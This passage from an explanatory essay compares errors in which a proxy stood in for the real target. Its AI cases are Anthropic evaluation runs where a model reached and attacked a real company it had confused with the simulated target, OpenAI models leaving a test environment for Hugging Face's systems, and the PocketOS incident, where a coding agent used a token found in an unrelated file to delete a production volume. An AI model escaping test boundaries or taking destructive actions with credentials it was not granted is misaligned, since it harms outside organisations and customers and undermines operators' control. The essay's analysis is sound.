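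Neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed for some time. The earliest incidents date from April 2026, though the post doesn't give separate dates for these four runs. OpenAI later disclosed that its own models had left a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 past runs in which a model could have obtained internet access. It began on July 23 and had identified all three incidents by the next day. By the time of the post, Anthropic had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had detected anything itself.

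The search was quick, which suggests that the evidence had been easy to find. The runs had produced ordinary transcripts, but close reading seemed unnecessary because both firms assumed the network was sealed. Anthropic acknowledges that testing every route to the internet beforehand, watching the logs in real time, or reviewing the transcripts more thoroughly could have exposed the problem sooner.

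Six runs out of 141,006 is a poor measure of how often an agent will confuse two things with the same name, because most of the runs probably offered no real namesake to find. A better measure would be the share of runs of this one exercise in which the model targeted the real company, but the post doesn't give the total number of those runs. The post is also Anthropic's own account of its error. Anthropic said it was discussing an independent review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

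### PocketOS

PocketOS makes software for car rental businesses. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the storage volume that held its production data, the live records its customers relied on. The agent had been working in the staging environment, a separate copy for testing changes, and had apparently assumed the deletion would affect only staging.

Jer Crane, the company's founder, published an account soon afterwards. He wrote that the agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, had a problem with its login details and decided to fix it by deleting a volume at the hosting provider Railway. It used an access token it had found in an unrelated file. The deletion took a single call and a few seconds.

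The agent needed to know which environment the volume served, and the volume's identifier didn't show that. If staging and production shared the volume, the identifier was coarser than the task required, and deleting the volume would inevitably delete production data too. If only production used the volume, the identifier was specific enough, but the agent chose the wrong volume. Checking what was attached to the volume before the deletion took effect would have caught either mistake.

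When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would be limited to staging and hadn't checked. This explanation is weak evidence of what happened during the run, though many news reports treated it as a confession. The agent wrote it after learning that the data were gone, in reply to someone who was plainly upset, and a language model can produce a plausible explanation for an action whether or not that explanation is accurate. The log of the call shows that the agent deleted the volume, but not whether it guessed at the scope of the deletion or never considered it.

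The accounts also differ on two points, the data loss and the token. Crane first reported that the backups had been lost with the volume and that the newest copy he could restore was three months old. Railway later recovered the data, so early reports of a permanent loss were wrong. Crane said that PocketOS had created the token to manage domain names and hadn't known it could delete volumes, while Railway's chief executive described it as a token with full permissions that the customer had given to an agent. The agent was mistaken about the volume in either case, but the main fault lies in the provider's design if Crane's description is right, and in the customer's handling of the token if Railway's is.

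PocketOS noticed the deletion quickly because its live service needed the data. If the agent had deleted a volume of old invoices that nobody opens until the end of the tax year, the same wrong assumption could have gone unnoticed for months.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | What the task required | What stood in for it | How long it lasted | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flint | The water system serving each home | ZIP code | The state's July 2015 reading held until early October | A hospital's blood tests, then home addresses |
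| TransUnion | The individual person | First and last names | At least 2002 to 2011 | Customers who lost a sale and sued |
| Health programme | Health need | Predicted cost | Unclear; the data cover 2013 to 2015 | Researchers who had both scores and health records |
| Anthropic's evaluation | The simulated target | Company name | At most from April to July 2026 | A review after another developer's incident |
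| PocketOS | The environment a volume served | A volume assumed to be staging's | Very briefly | Missing live data |

In the four cases where the error lasted, the substitute was a real value that gave a usable result, and the obvious check relied on the same substitute. TransUnion could confirm that the names matched, and the health program's developers could confirm that it predicted cost. Each error came to light through information from outside that check, such as an address, a customer with a different date of birth, a blood pressure reading or a transcript.

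The people harmed were also rarely the ones who read the output. A patient who isn't offered extra help doesn't see the score that ruled them out, and parents in Flint couldn't see how the state had grouped their children's tests. At PocketOS, by contrast, the company that ran the agent was among the first harmed, so it hardly needed anyone else to report the problem. A firm can use this difference to decide where to check most carefully. A team will probably notice a wrong figure that hurts its own work, but someone has to check deliberately for errors that would hurt customers who never see the figure.

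The errors took different forms. In Flint, ZIP codes grouped unaffected children with affected ones, which made a real problem look smaller. TransUnion's use of names had the opposite effect, flagging people as suspects who weren't. The health program changed the order in which patients got help, so some gained and others lost while the total number of places stayed the same. In Anthropic's exercise, the model attacked one wrong target, which no average or total would have revealed.

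The remedies also differ. Michigan had home addresses and TransUnion had dates of birth, so each could have switched to a finer identifier with the data it held. TransUnion also knew about the problem, because it had already lost a lawsuit over its alerts. The hospital had to choose another proxy. In Anthropic's exercise, only the testers could have told the model which systems were in scope.

These cases can't show how common such errors are or how long they typically last, because they include only errors that somebody eventually had a reason to look for and the data to find. Substitutions that nobody has found may well have lasted longer or done less visible harm.
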